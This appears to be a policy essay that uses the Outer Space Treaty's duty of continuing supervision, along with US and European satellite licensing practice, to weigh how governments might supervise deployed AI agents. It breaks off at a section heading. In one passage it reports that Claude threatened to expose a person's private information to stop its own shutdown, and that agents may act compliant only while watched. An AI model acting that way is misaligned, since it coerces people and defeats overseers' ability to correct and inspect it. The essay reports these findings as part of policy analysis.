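# Continuing supervision of deployed AI agents: what it would require, judged by the record of space licensing

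## The treaty duty and what it left open

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the founding agreement of international space law, makes states responsible for what private companies do in space. It requires states to give permission before an activity starts (authorisation) and keep watch afterwards (continuing supervision). The treaty defines neither term, so national regulators have had to work out what supervision consists of. Over the decades they have introduced licence conditions, registers, reporting duties, disposal rules and penalties, some of which failed.

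That record matters because governments face a similar task with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many steps through software tools with little human direction. An agent can pass every test before release and still do something unwelcome months later, so approval at the start gives little assurance about its later behavior. In space, states accepted a duty of continuing supervision before there was much of an industry, and then had to work out what that duty required.

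### The wording and where it came from

Article VI has three sentences, which the legal scholar Jack Wright Nelson analyses in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). In the first, states accept "international responsibility" for their "national activities" in space, whether government bodies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out, and responsibility for "assuring" that these activities conform to the treaty. The second contains the supervision duty, under which the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The third concerns international organisations, which share responsibility with their member states.

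The duty began as a bargain between the two superpowers. Von der Dunk (2011) writes in *The Origins of Authorisation* that the Soviet Union opposed private activity in space on principle, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. The Americans did not expect many companies to enter quickly. They set up a government-driven monopoly, the Comsat Corporation, for satellite communications, the first commercial use in sight. On 6 June 1962 the Soviet delegation submitted a draft declaration of principles to the United Nations. Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, lists three of its proposals that never reached the final text, including one that would have allowed only states to act in space.

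The two sides instead settled on a trade, which von der Dunk sums up as "private activity but public responsibility". Companies could go to space if a state answered for them. The Soviet jurists Zhukov and Kolosov, whom Nelson quotes, argued that whether a country lets private firms into space is its internal affair, but that other countries should be able to deal with a government and not with "private businessmen". The General Assembly put the compromise into a declaration in December 1963, and the treaty repeats that passage almost word for word.

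The negotiators of 1966 spent very little time on this duty. Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, both lawyers at NASA, recorded the talks in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967). The article came from the Soviet draft, and the American draft had nothing comparable. The American delegate asked for one change, from "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, and debate on the first two sentences ended there. Their account doesn't record anyone asking what supervising a company in orbit would involve. Dembling and Arons conceded that the terms were open to different interpretations, and said only that the article seemed to require "a certain minimum of licensing and enforced adherence to government-imposed regulations". They were clear, however, that strictly private, unregulated activity in space would remain unlawful even once private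 activity had become commonplace.

A late change of wording also made it less clear which state holds the duty. The text that the working group accepted on 1 August 1966, reproduced in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), still gave the duty to "the State concerned". The final treaty gives it to "the appropriate State Party". Von der Dunk regrets the change because the older phrase pointed fairly plainly to whichever state bore responsibility, while the newer one leaves unclear which state is appropriate when several have a claim. Scholars have proposed the state that launched the object, the state most closely involved, and the state from which the company mainly operates. In practice, every state that has passed a licensing law has treated itself as the appropriate one.

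### Two readings of "national activities"

Lawyers still disagree about whose conduct the first sentence covers. Most accept the broad reading, that a state is responsible for all the space activities of its nationals, including companies. On the narrow reading, a state is responsible only for activities that general international law already attributes to it, such as those of a company acting under the state's direction and control.

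The broad reading owes most to the jurist Bin Cheng. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) reconstructs his argument. Many treaties oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, and such clauses normally create a duty of due diligence, under which a state is at fault only if it fails to take reasonable care. Article VI has a clause of that kind, but the word "and" joins it to a separate and prior acceptance of responsibility, so Cheng argued that this responsibility must be something more. He also appears to have relied on a rule against reading words as redundant. If "national activities" meant only the state's own activities, the mention of non-governmental entities would add nothing to existing law. The bargain of the 1960s supplied historical support. On this reading, when a company's conduct in space breaches an international obligation, the breach counts as its state's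 own. Cheng identifies that state by jurisdiction and not by nationality alone, so a state answers for the activities it has the legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argued for the narrow reading in a 2010 book. He complained that Cheng and others had never stated their method, and he worked step by step through the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In Article II of the space treaty, which forbids "national appropriation", "national" refers to acts of states. Article IX distinguishes activities planned by a state from those planned by "its nationals", so the drafters had a word for private persons and did not use it in Article VI. Schmeichel added that a short treaty of basic principles is an odd place for a dramatic departure from general law, particularly one the negotiators hardly discussed.

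States have mostly behaved as if Cheng were right. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same duty to entities under a state's "jurisdiction", and Canada and New Zealand have written space laws that reach their nationals abroad. Stotler finds both positions defensible, but thinks that Schmeichel follows the Vienna rules more closely and sees problems with Cheng's broad reading. If a company's acts are legally its state's acts, they may also count as state practice and so help to make international law. Large operators that started early would then have an influence on the law that nobody voted to give them. The broad reading also complicates the law of neutrality when commercial satellites serve one side in a war, as SpaceX's Starlink network has done for Ukraine.

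This dispute matters less for supervision than one might expect. The word "national" occurs only in the first sentence. The second covers the activities of non-governmental entities without that qualifier, so a state must authorise and supervise them on either reading. The narrow reading removes the standard to supervise against, since the obligation to assure conformity with the treaty attaches only to "national activities", and a purely private mission might then fall outside it. Nelson doubts that this loophole would work in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. A state that supervises properly should notice a violation, and one that misses it can be accused of failing to supervise. Nelson also suggests that authorising and supervising a company could be enough to attribute its conduct to the state, so a government that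 licensed an arms manufacturer to test weapons on the Moon might be responsible either way. This last argument looks the weakest, because governments license many businesses without answering internationally for what those businesses do, but the other two are enough to give the duty practical force.

In *Authorization of Space Activities*, by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, the space scientist Moriba Jah takes the treaty's word "continuing" literally, as oversight that leaves no activity unwatched. By that standard, Jah writes, governments authorise quite well but none can supervise, and the growing number of satellites makes the shortfall worse. Jah would withhold authorisation from any company that does not hand over the data a supervisor would need. Few people in 1967 are likely to have meant the word so strictly, but the treaty contains no weaker standard.

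### What the General Assembly recommended in 2013

The closest thing to an international account of the duty came 46 years later, in 2013, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 68/74, *Recommendations on national legislation*, which lists eight elements for states to consider when they write space laws.

Paragraph 1 covers launch, return, the running of launch sites and the control of objects in orbit, and lets states add design and manufacture. Under paragraph 2, each state should cover activities carried out from its territory and those of its citizens and companies elsewhere, but hold back where another state already exercises jurisdiction, so that companies do not face the same requirements twice. Under paragraph 3, a competent national authority should grant permissions, and the law should set out clearly how that authority can modify, suspend or revoke them. Under paragraph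 4, the conditions of a permission should fit the state's treaty obligations and help to limit both interference with other space activities and risks to people, property and the environment. They may also cover the applicant's expertise and technical standards, especially those on space debris.

In paragraph 5, the Assembly says that appropriate procedures should ensure "continuing supervision and monitoring", and gives as examples "a system of on-site inspections or a more general reporting requirement". Because these are alternatives, a regulator that visits control rooms and one that only files company reports can both claim to follow the paragraph, though only the first can independently check whether the reports are true. The paragraph also does not specify how often inspections or reporting should happen. For enforcement, a state could suspend or revoke the authorisation, impose penalties,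 or do both.

Under paragraph 6, a national authority should keep a registry of launched objects. The state may ask operators (the companies that control the satellites) to report changes in an object's main characteristics, especially when it stops working. Under paragraph 7, states could find ways to recover from operators what they have to pay for damage, and could require insurance.

Paragraph 8 covers the sale of a satellite already in orbit, which the drafters of 1966 do not seem to have considered. The new owner may be a company that the original regulator has never examined, possibly in another country. The Assembly recommends that supervision stay with the object through any transfer of ownership or control. It suggests requiring either a new authorisation for the transfer or the submission of information about the change, which is again a choice between a strong instrument and a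 weak one.

All of this is advice. The verbs are "should", "may" and "could", and the preamble states that nothing in the recommendations constitutes "an authoritative interpretation or a proposed amendment" of the space treaties. A company could not use the resolution to prove that its regulator had done enough, and another state could not use it to prove a breach. It does carry some weight as evidence of how states read the treaty. According to Stotler, von der Dunk's *Scoping National Space Law* (2019) cites it to show that states take "national activities" to include nearly everything under their jurisdiction. The resolution mainly shows how little states were willing to agree on about the content of supervision. Aoki and colleagues note that some of the roughly 25 countries with space laws apply them only on their own territory or only to their own nationals. United States law does not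 clearly assign a supervisor for some newer activities in orbit.

### AI agents, and the treaty as a model for them

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) introduces AI agents with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Anthropic told Claude to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to demand. At one point it also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, because Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to staff who asked for them.

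The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" instead, and distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work. Anthropic was both developer and deployer when it used the agent in its own office. If a chain of kiosks used the same agent to order stock, the chain would be the deployer and Anthropic the developer. There might also be another firm between them that had turned the model into a product for shops.

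*Lessons from history* (2020), by Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the space treaty as a guide for governing AI. Harding mostly admired the politics. Rivals close to nuclear war agreed on a text before anyone had landed on the Moon. They kept it short and limited it to what they could settle, which Harding calls "a feature and not a flaw". Harding also credits President Kennedy's leadership. Harding has since used the treaty to argue against describing AI as an arms race, saying that such talk helps to bring the race about. The most recent example is an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*.

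Article VI hardly figures in this discussion. Harding even counts private companies among the things the treaty failed to foresee, and writes that the abilities of firms such as SpaceX "are not accounted for". That is mistaken about the text, since private companies were one of the main things the superpowers argued about, and Article VI is the result. But it is fair to say that the drafters, who had Comsat in mind, did not expect one private owner to have a fleet of thousands of satellites.

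Others have doubted that the treaty is a good model. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules would soon be wrong or out of date, and that governments would also need a body able to adjust them. He added that algorithms were already everywhere, unlike the rockets of the 1960s. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that Cold War space institutions no longer serve their original purpose. The Belfer Center (2025) finds no viable way at present to turn even widely accepted space norms into binding law, though it also judges the existing treaties to be the only rules that spacefaring nations consistently follow.

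These criticisms concern the treaty as a diplomatic achievement and the chances of repeating it. They apply less to Article VI, which doesn't require a world regulator. According to the Belfer Center, no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision. Under Article VI, each state supervises its own companies by its own methods and is accountable to the other states for the result. A government could copy the supervision now, without a treaty.

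### Where satellites and agents differ

No treaty makes a state responsible for the AI agents that its companies build or run. Under general international law, as von der Dunk explains, a state answers for private conduct only indirectly, when it has failed to take due care, and Article VI is an exception for space activities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) looks to existing law, including human rights law, for an international obligation to regulate AI, but human rights law binds states and places no duty on AI companies to take precautions. The EU's AI Act does place duties directly on developers and deployers, including foreign ones that sell into the European market, but a company's breach is not a breach by its home state. A government whose citizens are harmed by an AI agent therefore cannot identify a state that must answer for the harm, and the developer's home state does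 not face the liability for damage that gives launching states a financial reason to supervise.

Satellites are also far easier to count than agents. Nelson reports one rocket launch every 36 hours in 2024 and one every 28 hours in 2025, when the rate was a little over 300 a year. A single rocket can carry dozens of satellites, and Starlink alone has several thousand, but each launch has a site, a date and a price that keeps casual entrants out. Starting another copy of an agent takes an account and a modest payment, and one deployer can run hundreds.

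A satellite's supervisor also does not depend wholly on what the operator chooses to disclose. In December 2021 China notified the United Nations that Starlink satellites had come dangerously near its space station, which, according to War on the Rocks, had to move twice to avoid them. China could observe the encounters from outside and name the company, but it could not observe the reason for them, and a Chinese source wondered whether SpaceX was deliberately testing how China would react. An AI agent's conduct is mostly not visible from outside. The evidence is in the records of the developer and the deployer, and neither has all of it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the model's developer has the technical expertise, the deployer knows what the agent is being used for, and some risks arise only when a particular model is combined with a particular set of tools. A supervisor who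 questions only the developer or only the deployer will therefore get an incomplete answer, even if it is honest.

The other large difference is predictability. When a satellite is not firing its thrusters, anyone with tracking data can calculate its path well ahead and warn of a collision. This advantage is shrinking a little, since some satellites now manoeuvre on their own, and War on the Rocks observes that the treaty's provision for consultation between states assumes decisions at human speed. Agents are harder to predict. Anthropic repeated the vending-machine trial some months later with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Those were the models of 2025, and later ones may well keep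 better accounts, but a supervisor should worry that good results in one office did not predict results in the next.

Unlike a satellite in orbit, an agent may also respond to being watched. In another Anthropic experiment, set in a simulated company, Claude learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information about someone unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues cite this experiment alongside research finding that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not. An inspection that the agent can recognise may therefore reveal little about how it normally behaves.

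## Decide which activities are supervised, and by whom

Before anyone can supervise a company, a law has to settle which activities need permission and which office supervises them. The space treaty leaves both questions to each state. Austria, Belgium and France each passed one statute and made one minister responsible. In the United States, Congress assigned regulators piecemeal, one for each kind of activity it had in mind at the time, and companies have since come up with activities that none of those regulators covers. Governments are mostly following the American pattern for AI agents, probably without having chosen it.

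### One law and one authority

Belgium's 2005 space law covers launching a space object, operating it in flight and guiding it. Anyone who wants to do any of these from Belgian territory needs permission from a single minister. Austria's Outer Space Act of 2011 is similar but also applies to Austrian citizens and companies abroad. Under France's 2008 law, one minister grants permission and engineers at the national space agency, CNES, check the technical file, so the licensing authority doesn't have to employ every expert.

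In all three countries, the duty applies to anyone who controls an object in space, whatever the object is for. A company with a repair craft or an orbiting billboard has to apply to the same minister as a company with a weather camera. The minister considers the purpose when deciding whether to approve the activity. Austria's minister, for example, cannot approve an activity that would put the country in breach of its international obligations. An Austrian satellite company still needs separate permission to use radio frequencies under telecommunications law, but the minister is already responsible for supervising space activities that nobody had thought of in 2011.

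Neither Austria nor Belgium has a large space industry, so their ministries receive few applications and can study each one as a whole. Their experience is weak evidence of whether one office could handle the number of applications in the United States.

### The American division

Three agencies license space activities in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, licenses launch and re-entry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio, and the Commerce Department licenses remote sensing, or observing the Earth from orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces this division to separate acts of Congress. Satellite servicing, in which one craft docks with another to refuel or repair it, fits none of these categories, and neither do private space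 stations, factories in orbit or mining on the Moon. All of these need a rocket and a radio, and therefore licenses from the FAA and the FCC, but neither agency has clear authority over what they do in space.

For a while the FAA tried to cover the gap with its payload review, a check on what a rocket carries. By statute the agency may stop a launch that would jeopardise, among other things, a foreign policy interest of the United States. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, by the space lawyer Laura Montgomery (2018), describes how the agency used this power. In 1999 a company called INTRASPACE wanted to launch a nuclear-powered space tug. The FAA replied, in a letter that survives as a draft, that it could find no agency with continuing control over the tug in orbit, and that it would not license the launch without a favourable review. In 2004 it approved a model habitat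 from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the issue of continuing control. Ten years later it encouraged Bigelow's plans for a lunar habitat but withheld the assurance it had given before. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, reasoning that it could enforce what the company had promised in its application and that this amounted to continuing supervision. A company planning something new could hardly have predicted the FAA's response from these four cases. The review also takes place before launch, so it suits authorisation better than supervision after launch.

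### Earendil-1

The gap became obvious in July 2026. Reflect Orbital, an American company, wants to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it from orbit. Its first test satellite, Earendil-1, weighs 142 kilograms and is to unfold a thin-film mirror 18 metres on a side. According to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*, the mirror could light a patch of ground a few kilometres across for several minutes, perhaps as brightly as a full moon. The company plans as many as 50,000 such satellites. Astronomers objected that the light would damage research telescopes and might briefly blind pilots and drivers, and others worried about wildlife that depends on darkness.

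They took these objections to the FCC because it was the agency reviewing an application. The American Astronomical Society petitioned it to refuse the licence, and more than 1,800 people wrote letters. The International Astronomical Union asked for conditions if the FCC said yes, including a ban on pointing the beam within 160 kilometres of an observatory and a plan for publishing the pointing schedule. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) granted the licence on 9 July and imposed none of these conditions. The agency had checked the radio frequencies and the plan for avoiding debris, but it held that the mirror was "too attenuated from the Commission's action of approving use of spectrum". The licence therefore covers the radio link that steers the mirror but not where the mirror points, which is outside the agency's authority.

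The legal reasoning is fairly strong. American courts have repeatedly told the FCC that it cannot turn a general duty to serve the public interest into powers that Congress never gave it. The order cites *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. The FCC also argued that, even if it had the power, one satellite was unlikely to do the harm people feared. It limited the licence to two years instead of the usual 15, and pointed out that Reflect Orbital had promised to work with astronomers and that the licence requires it to keep its promises. But if the agency has no authority over the mirror, it is unclear how far it could enforce a promise about where the mirror points.

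The astronomers replied that the same logic would stop the FCC from considering a fleet of 50,000. On 6 August the environmental law group Earthjustice, DarkSky International and three other organisations filed a *Petition* (2026), published by PEER, asking the FCC to reverse the grant. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had said more broadly at a congressional hearing on 15 July that "No federal agency has the statutory authority to oversee novel space missions."

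In 2015 Congress told the Obama administration to propose a system of "mission authorization", the American term for permission that covers the activity in space itself. The administration chose the Department of Transportation to run it. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill giving Commerce the role nearly passed in 2018 but failed for unrelated reasons. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress its own plan just as a House committee was about to take up a different one, and the effort stalled again. Meanwhile, The Space Review counts three companies that have launched commercial lunar landers, and a subsidiary of Northrop Grumman has twice sent up craft to extend the lives of ageing satellites. Industry representatives complain mainly that the uncertainty puts off investors. The problem for everyone else is that no office can refuse a mission that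 looks harmful.

### Space Commerce Certification

The Trump administration has now gone ahead without Congress. In August 2025 it issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose a process for activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, and the department's Office of Space Commerce published its plan in March 2026. That plan, *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), describes a free, optional certificate that any American company planning a "novel" mission can apply for. Satellite servicing, orbital data centres, private stations and work on the Moon would qualify, but ordinary communications and imaging satellites would not, since they already have a regulator.

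An applicant describes the spacecraft and the mission and signs attestations about its conduct. The office sends the file to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond and can ask for up to two 30-day extensions. The Secretary of Commerce has 120 days from the complete application to decide, or 180 if agencies disagree. A dispute that the secretaries cannot settle goes to the President. The proposal has a presumption of approval, under which the Secretary must certify within the time limit unless there is a valid ground for refusal. The Space Review reported that an application would be approved automatically if the office did nothing for 120 days, but the proposal contains no such rule.

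There are four grounds for refusing a certificate. The first is that the applicant is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments. The other three are that the mission is likely to harm national security, to break the country's international obligations or damage its foreign relations, or to create unacceptable danger to space operations or the public. These three justify refusal only if no condition on the certificate would deal with the problem. An agency that wants a refusal, or even a condition, must show in writing that the risk is specific and compelling (not just "generalized concerns"), that its remedy would work, that the government cannot already handle the risk some other way, and that nothing less restrictive would do.

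Under this list, danger to pilots from Earendil-1 would count as public safety, and a foreign government's complaint might count as foreign relations. A brighter sky over an observatory, or disturbed wildlife, would not count on its own. So the certificate would give the mirror a supervisor, but that supervisor would have no grounds to act on much of what people had objected to.

Its legal basis is also thin. The office relies on two phrases in its founding statute, which tell it to foster the growth of the space industry and to seek the removal of legal and institutional "impediments to space commerce". It thinks this is enough for a voluntary scheme. Courtney Freeman, formerly a senior lawyer at the FAA, is doubtful in Adams and Reese's *Cleared for Launch*. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take comments before they adopt it, and the office avoids this step by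 calling the scheme voluntary. It says companies can use the existing licences instead, but the scheme exists because those licences don't cover these missions. Freeman thinks a company that was refused could challenge the whole process in court, and that after *Loper Bright* specific authority from Congress would be safer. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, partly agrees. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) reports that Jordan conceded to the House subcommittee that filling the gaps completely may take powers the office does not have.

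Industry groups have mostly welcomed the plan. In Breaking Defense's *Industry bullish on DoC draft license process for novel space activities* (2026), Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dissents. He expects some companies not to apply, because applying invites every interested agency to raise objections and a refusal could end a company's business plan, while companies that don't apply can carry on as before. "Under this plan, the process will have no teeth," Swope said. The office responds that the certificate will save paperwork, because the FCC could accept it in place of its own debris review and the FAA in place of part of the payload review. If the FCC also made holding the certificate a condition of a radio licence, violating the certificate's terms would breach the licence, which would indirectly give the scheme some force.

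So far that is only a possibility. The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026), which opened a pilot in August, states that a certificate granted during the pilot has "no direct legal effect" on its own and that participants must still satisfy the FAA and the FCC separately. According to the office's web page *Space Commerce Certification*, it chose four companies for the pilot in November and released the first version of the application form for public comment. Congress first asked for a plan to supervise novel missions more than a decade ago, and the United States still has only this voluntary pilot and a draft form.

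### Whether companies need a supervisor at all

Montgomery argues that Article VI is not self-executing, meaning that agencies and courts cannot apply it directly without a further act of Congress. The argument is that the article's wording implies later action and leaves policy choices to the legislature. On this reading, until Congress names an activity and assigns it to an agency, an American company may carry it out without authorisation or supervision, and the FAA cannot use the treaty to block the launch of the company's payload.

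Montgomery goes further in a Ground Based Space Matters blog post, *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*, and claims that the United States is also meeting its treaty obligations to other countries. On this view, each state decides for itself what needs a permit and how often to inspect, because the treaty leaves its terms undefined. Nobody thinks a government must license a person playing the harp in space, for example. The argument goes that if Congress has not decided that an activity needs authorisation, the United States can leave it unlicensed and still comply with the treaty.

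The argument about American law is hard to fault, and it would explain why the FAA's answers were so inconsistent. The agency can reply that it was applying its own statute on foreign policy interests, not the treaty. But the argument does not settle what the United States owes other states, a question the 2018 paper expressly sets aside. A 2016 White House report, which Montgomery quotes, found that for new activities, existing rules "do not, by themselves, provide clear avenues" for meeting the Article VI duty. Congress wrote in 2015 that private use of space resources is "subject to authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government", but it named no agency to supervise it.

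The claim about other countries is weaker. If an activity needs no supervision merely because the legislature has never considered it, a state could fulfil Article VI by passing no space law at all, and the article's second sentence would require nothing. Dembling and Arons took the opposite view in 1967, that unregulated private activity would remain unlawful. A state may surely leave trivial conduct such as harp-playing alone, but that is a poor argument for leaving an 18-metre mirror unsupervised merely because the communications statute is about radio.

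### Who supervises AI agents now

None of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States licenses the operation of AI agents the way Belgium licenses the operation of satellites. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general statute, but it is largely a product-safety law, so most of its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the European market or puts it into service. The Act treats agents as AI systems, with no separate category for them, and the duties depend mainly on an agent's intended use.

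The chain of kiosks that uses an agent to order stock has few duties under the Act, because ordering stock is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the manager then has the same agent sort job applications, that use is high-risk, because recruitment is on the list, along with credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and several others. The chain may also take on the duties of a provider, since it has given a general tool a high-risk purpose that the developer never intended. This change of purpose takes only a one-sentence instruction to the agent, and it can happen without any authority learning of it. A change on this scale would usually require new hardware on a satellite.

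Responsibility for supervision is divided too. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, which power most agents. National market surveillance authorities oversee the systems that companies build on those models, although the AI Office can supervise both the model and the system when one company makes both. Gardhouse and colleagues see this division of monitoring and enforcement as one of the Act's weaknesses. They also criticise its reliance on industry self-regulation and the level of resources governments have given the supervisors. They think a framework designed for conventional AI systems suits agents badly and that lawmakers will have to change their approach soon.

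Much of the Act does not apply yet. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026, but an amendment passed this year delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. So at the end of 2026, a European supervisor can question the developer of the model, but the kiosk chain that uses the model to sort applicants does not yet owe the high-risk duties.

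Existing regulators can move sooner because they don't need a new law. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened enquiries in October 2026. That law covers much of what agents do, since an agent that reads email or keeps customer records is handling personal data, and the Commissioner can demand answers and impose fines. Financial and medical regulators have similar powers over the firms they license. But like the FCC, each regulator can act only within its own remit. If an agent wrecks a supplier's stock system without touching anyone's personal data, the Information Commissioner has no more authority over the damage than the FCC has over the mirror. The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, although laws in California and New York impose reporting duties on the largest developers.

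Two kinds of agent fall outside nearly all of this. The first is an agent that a developer runs inside its own company, as Anthropic did with its vending machine. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. According to its preamble, a model that the developer uses purely for internal processes should also stay outside the rules, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the same model is already on sale, its developer has the usual duties for it, so the gap is widest for models that a company uses before release or never releases. This is strange, because a company's own staff may give such a model access to source code and internal systems months before any customer sees it. Space law has no equivalent exemption, since Belgium's minister does not consider whether a satellite is for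 sale.

The other case is agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, equip with tools and run on a rented computer. The Act excuses developers who release models under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Either way, these developers cannot see what people do with their models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes over its developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and adding tools and instructions uses hardly any. The builder may still have duties for the finished system if its use is high-risk, but someone who runs an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act. A supervisor would first have to find that person, without the developer's help.

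### A general authority, sector regulators or certification

The argument for a general authority, as in Austria, is that no activity goes unsupervised merely because it is new. A single office could also build up scarce and expensive expertise, and look at the developer and the deployer together, which matters when each holds only part of the evidence. But running agents covers far more of the economy than operating space objects. An authority with power over every agent would supervise banks, hospitals and kiosks while knowing less about each than its existing regulator does. It would also need a threshold to avoid spending its time on trivial cases, such as an agent that sorts one person's holiday photographs.

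Sector regulators know what harm looks like in their field, and they already have inspectors and penalties. A medical regulator is far better placed than an AI office to judge whether a dosing agent is dangerous. But regulators have only the powers their statutes give them, and the American record suggests that they will either stretch those statutes, as the FAA did, or decline to, as the FCC did with the mirror. Splitting supervision among regulators also burdens companies. The Office of Space Commerce complains that three agencies collect overlapping information and review it on different timetables, and a deployer whose agent handles money, health records and hiring could face the same problem.

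Voluntary certification can start quickly because it does not have to wait for a legislature. The certifying office can also change its requirements as it learns from real applications, which is attractive when the technology changes every few months. But companies need a reason to apply. The American scheme can offer relief from the FAA's and the FCC's reviews. Most deployers of AI agents face no review before they start, so certification would have to attract them through government contracts, insurance or protection from liability. Even then, Swope's objection applies with more force to agents, because the companies with the most worrying plans have the least reason to volunteer.

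Sector regulators will continue to supervise agents in their own fields, and it would be wasteful to stop them. In July 2026 the United States had no office responsible for the activities that fell outside those fields, with the power to ask questions and refuse permission. For agents, that office could be fairly small, provided its legal authority applies whenever someone runs an agent above some threshold of capability or access, whether or not anyone has sold it. This rule would cover a developer's internal agents, but it would cover open-weight agents only through whoever deploys them, so it would miss any deployer the office cannot find. Voluntary certification could serve as a trial run while the legislature argues, as Jordan's office hopes its pilot will, but more than ten years of argument over mission authorization suggest that the trial could last a long time.

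## Keep track of what is deployed, who runs it and what has changed

An office with authority over AI agents can do little about an agent it doesn't know about. Space regulators deal with this problem by keeping registers. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that lists an object in its register keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires a launching state to keep such a register and to send the United Nations each object's launching state or states, designator or registration number, date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. Several states can qualify for the same object, and they must then agree which one registers it.

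National laws often require operators to report more. The UN space committee's *Schematic Overview of National Regulatory Frameworks for Space Activities* (COPUOS, 2025) describes many of these laws. Argentina makes owners and operators report their insurance, their precautions against polluting space, and the date they expect the object to disintegrate, come back or lose contact. Australia makes its register public, which at least lets outsiders point out mistakes.

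These registers become outdated because most of the information arrives around the time of launch. The convention requires one later report, when an object has left Earth orbit, and only as far as is feasible. States don't have to report that a satellite has failed or that another company has bought it. Argentina's expected date is a forecast, so a satellite that fails in its second year may still be listed with a ten-year life. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that states also report loss of function and changes of supervision, but the operator, who learns of a failure first, gains little by announcing it. A sale is even easier to miss, since the satellite stays in the same orbit and looks the same through a telescope. If the buyer's country was not a launching state, it cannot take over the registration under the convention.

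### When the operator changes

Some countries therefore control the sale itself. Austria requires authorisation for any change of operator, so the minister can examine the new company before it takes over. Belgium sets conditions on transfers of effective control of a space object, including those made through guarantee rights. These conditions could matter if a lender takes over a satellite from a company that cannot pay its debts.

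In the United States, nobody may transfer a satellite's radio licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the FCC's prior approval. R2 Space, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, received a licence for one satellite in December 2020. Meta Aerospace bought 61.75% of R2 Space on 25 March 2021, but R2 Space did not ask the FCC to approve the sale until 23 April. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of R2 Space, LLC* (2024), the company had also converted from a corporation into a limited liability company six days before the sale, without the required prior approval. R2 Space admitted the violations in February 2024. It agreed to pay $8,000 and to follow a three-year compliance plan, with a compliance officer, staff training and four reports to the agency.

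The penalty is tiny for a company that owns a satellite licence. The delay may have hurt more, because R2 Space wanted to sell the licence to ICEYE US, a subsidiary of a Finnish company, and the investigation was still holding up that sale. The FCC's satellite staff referred the case for investigation in August 2021, but the FCC didn't send its first letter of inquiry until July 2023. The FCC's account of the case begins with the company's own late application, so a buyer and seller who had said nothing might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

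Under part 25, the FCC's long-standing rulebook for satellites, an operator needs prior approval for any change that affects the parameters or conditions of its licence, unless the rules list an exception. A company may move a low-orbit satellite within its authorised orbital plane on ten days' notice if it certifies, among other things, that the move will not increase interference and that it will watch for collisions. It may make certain changes to a ground station without prior approval but must report them within 30 days. It may also replace ground equipment with electrically identical equipment without telling the FCC.

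In July 2026 the FCC adopted a new rulebook, part 100, to replace part 25. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) promises operators more flexibility and presumes that an application is acceptable if it complies with the rules, so that staff can concentrate on the parts that don't comply. A company can also file its ownership details once and attach them to several applications, which should make them easier to keep current.

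### What to count as one agent

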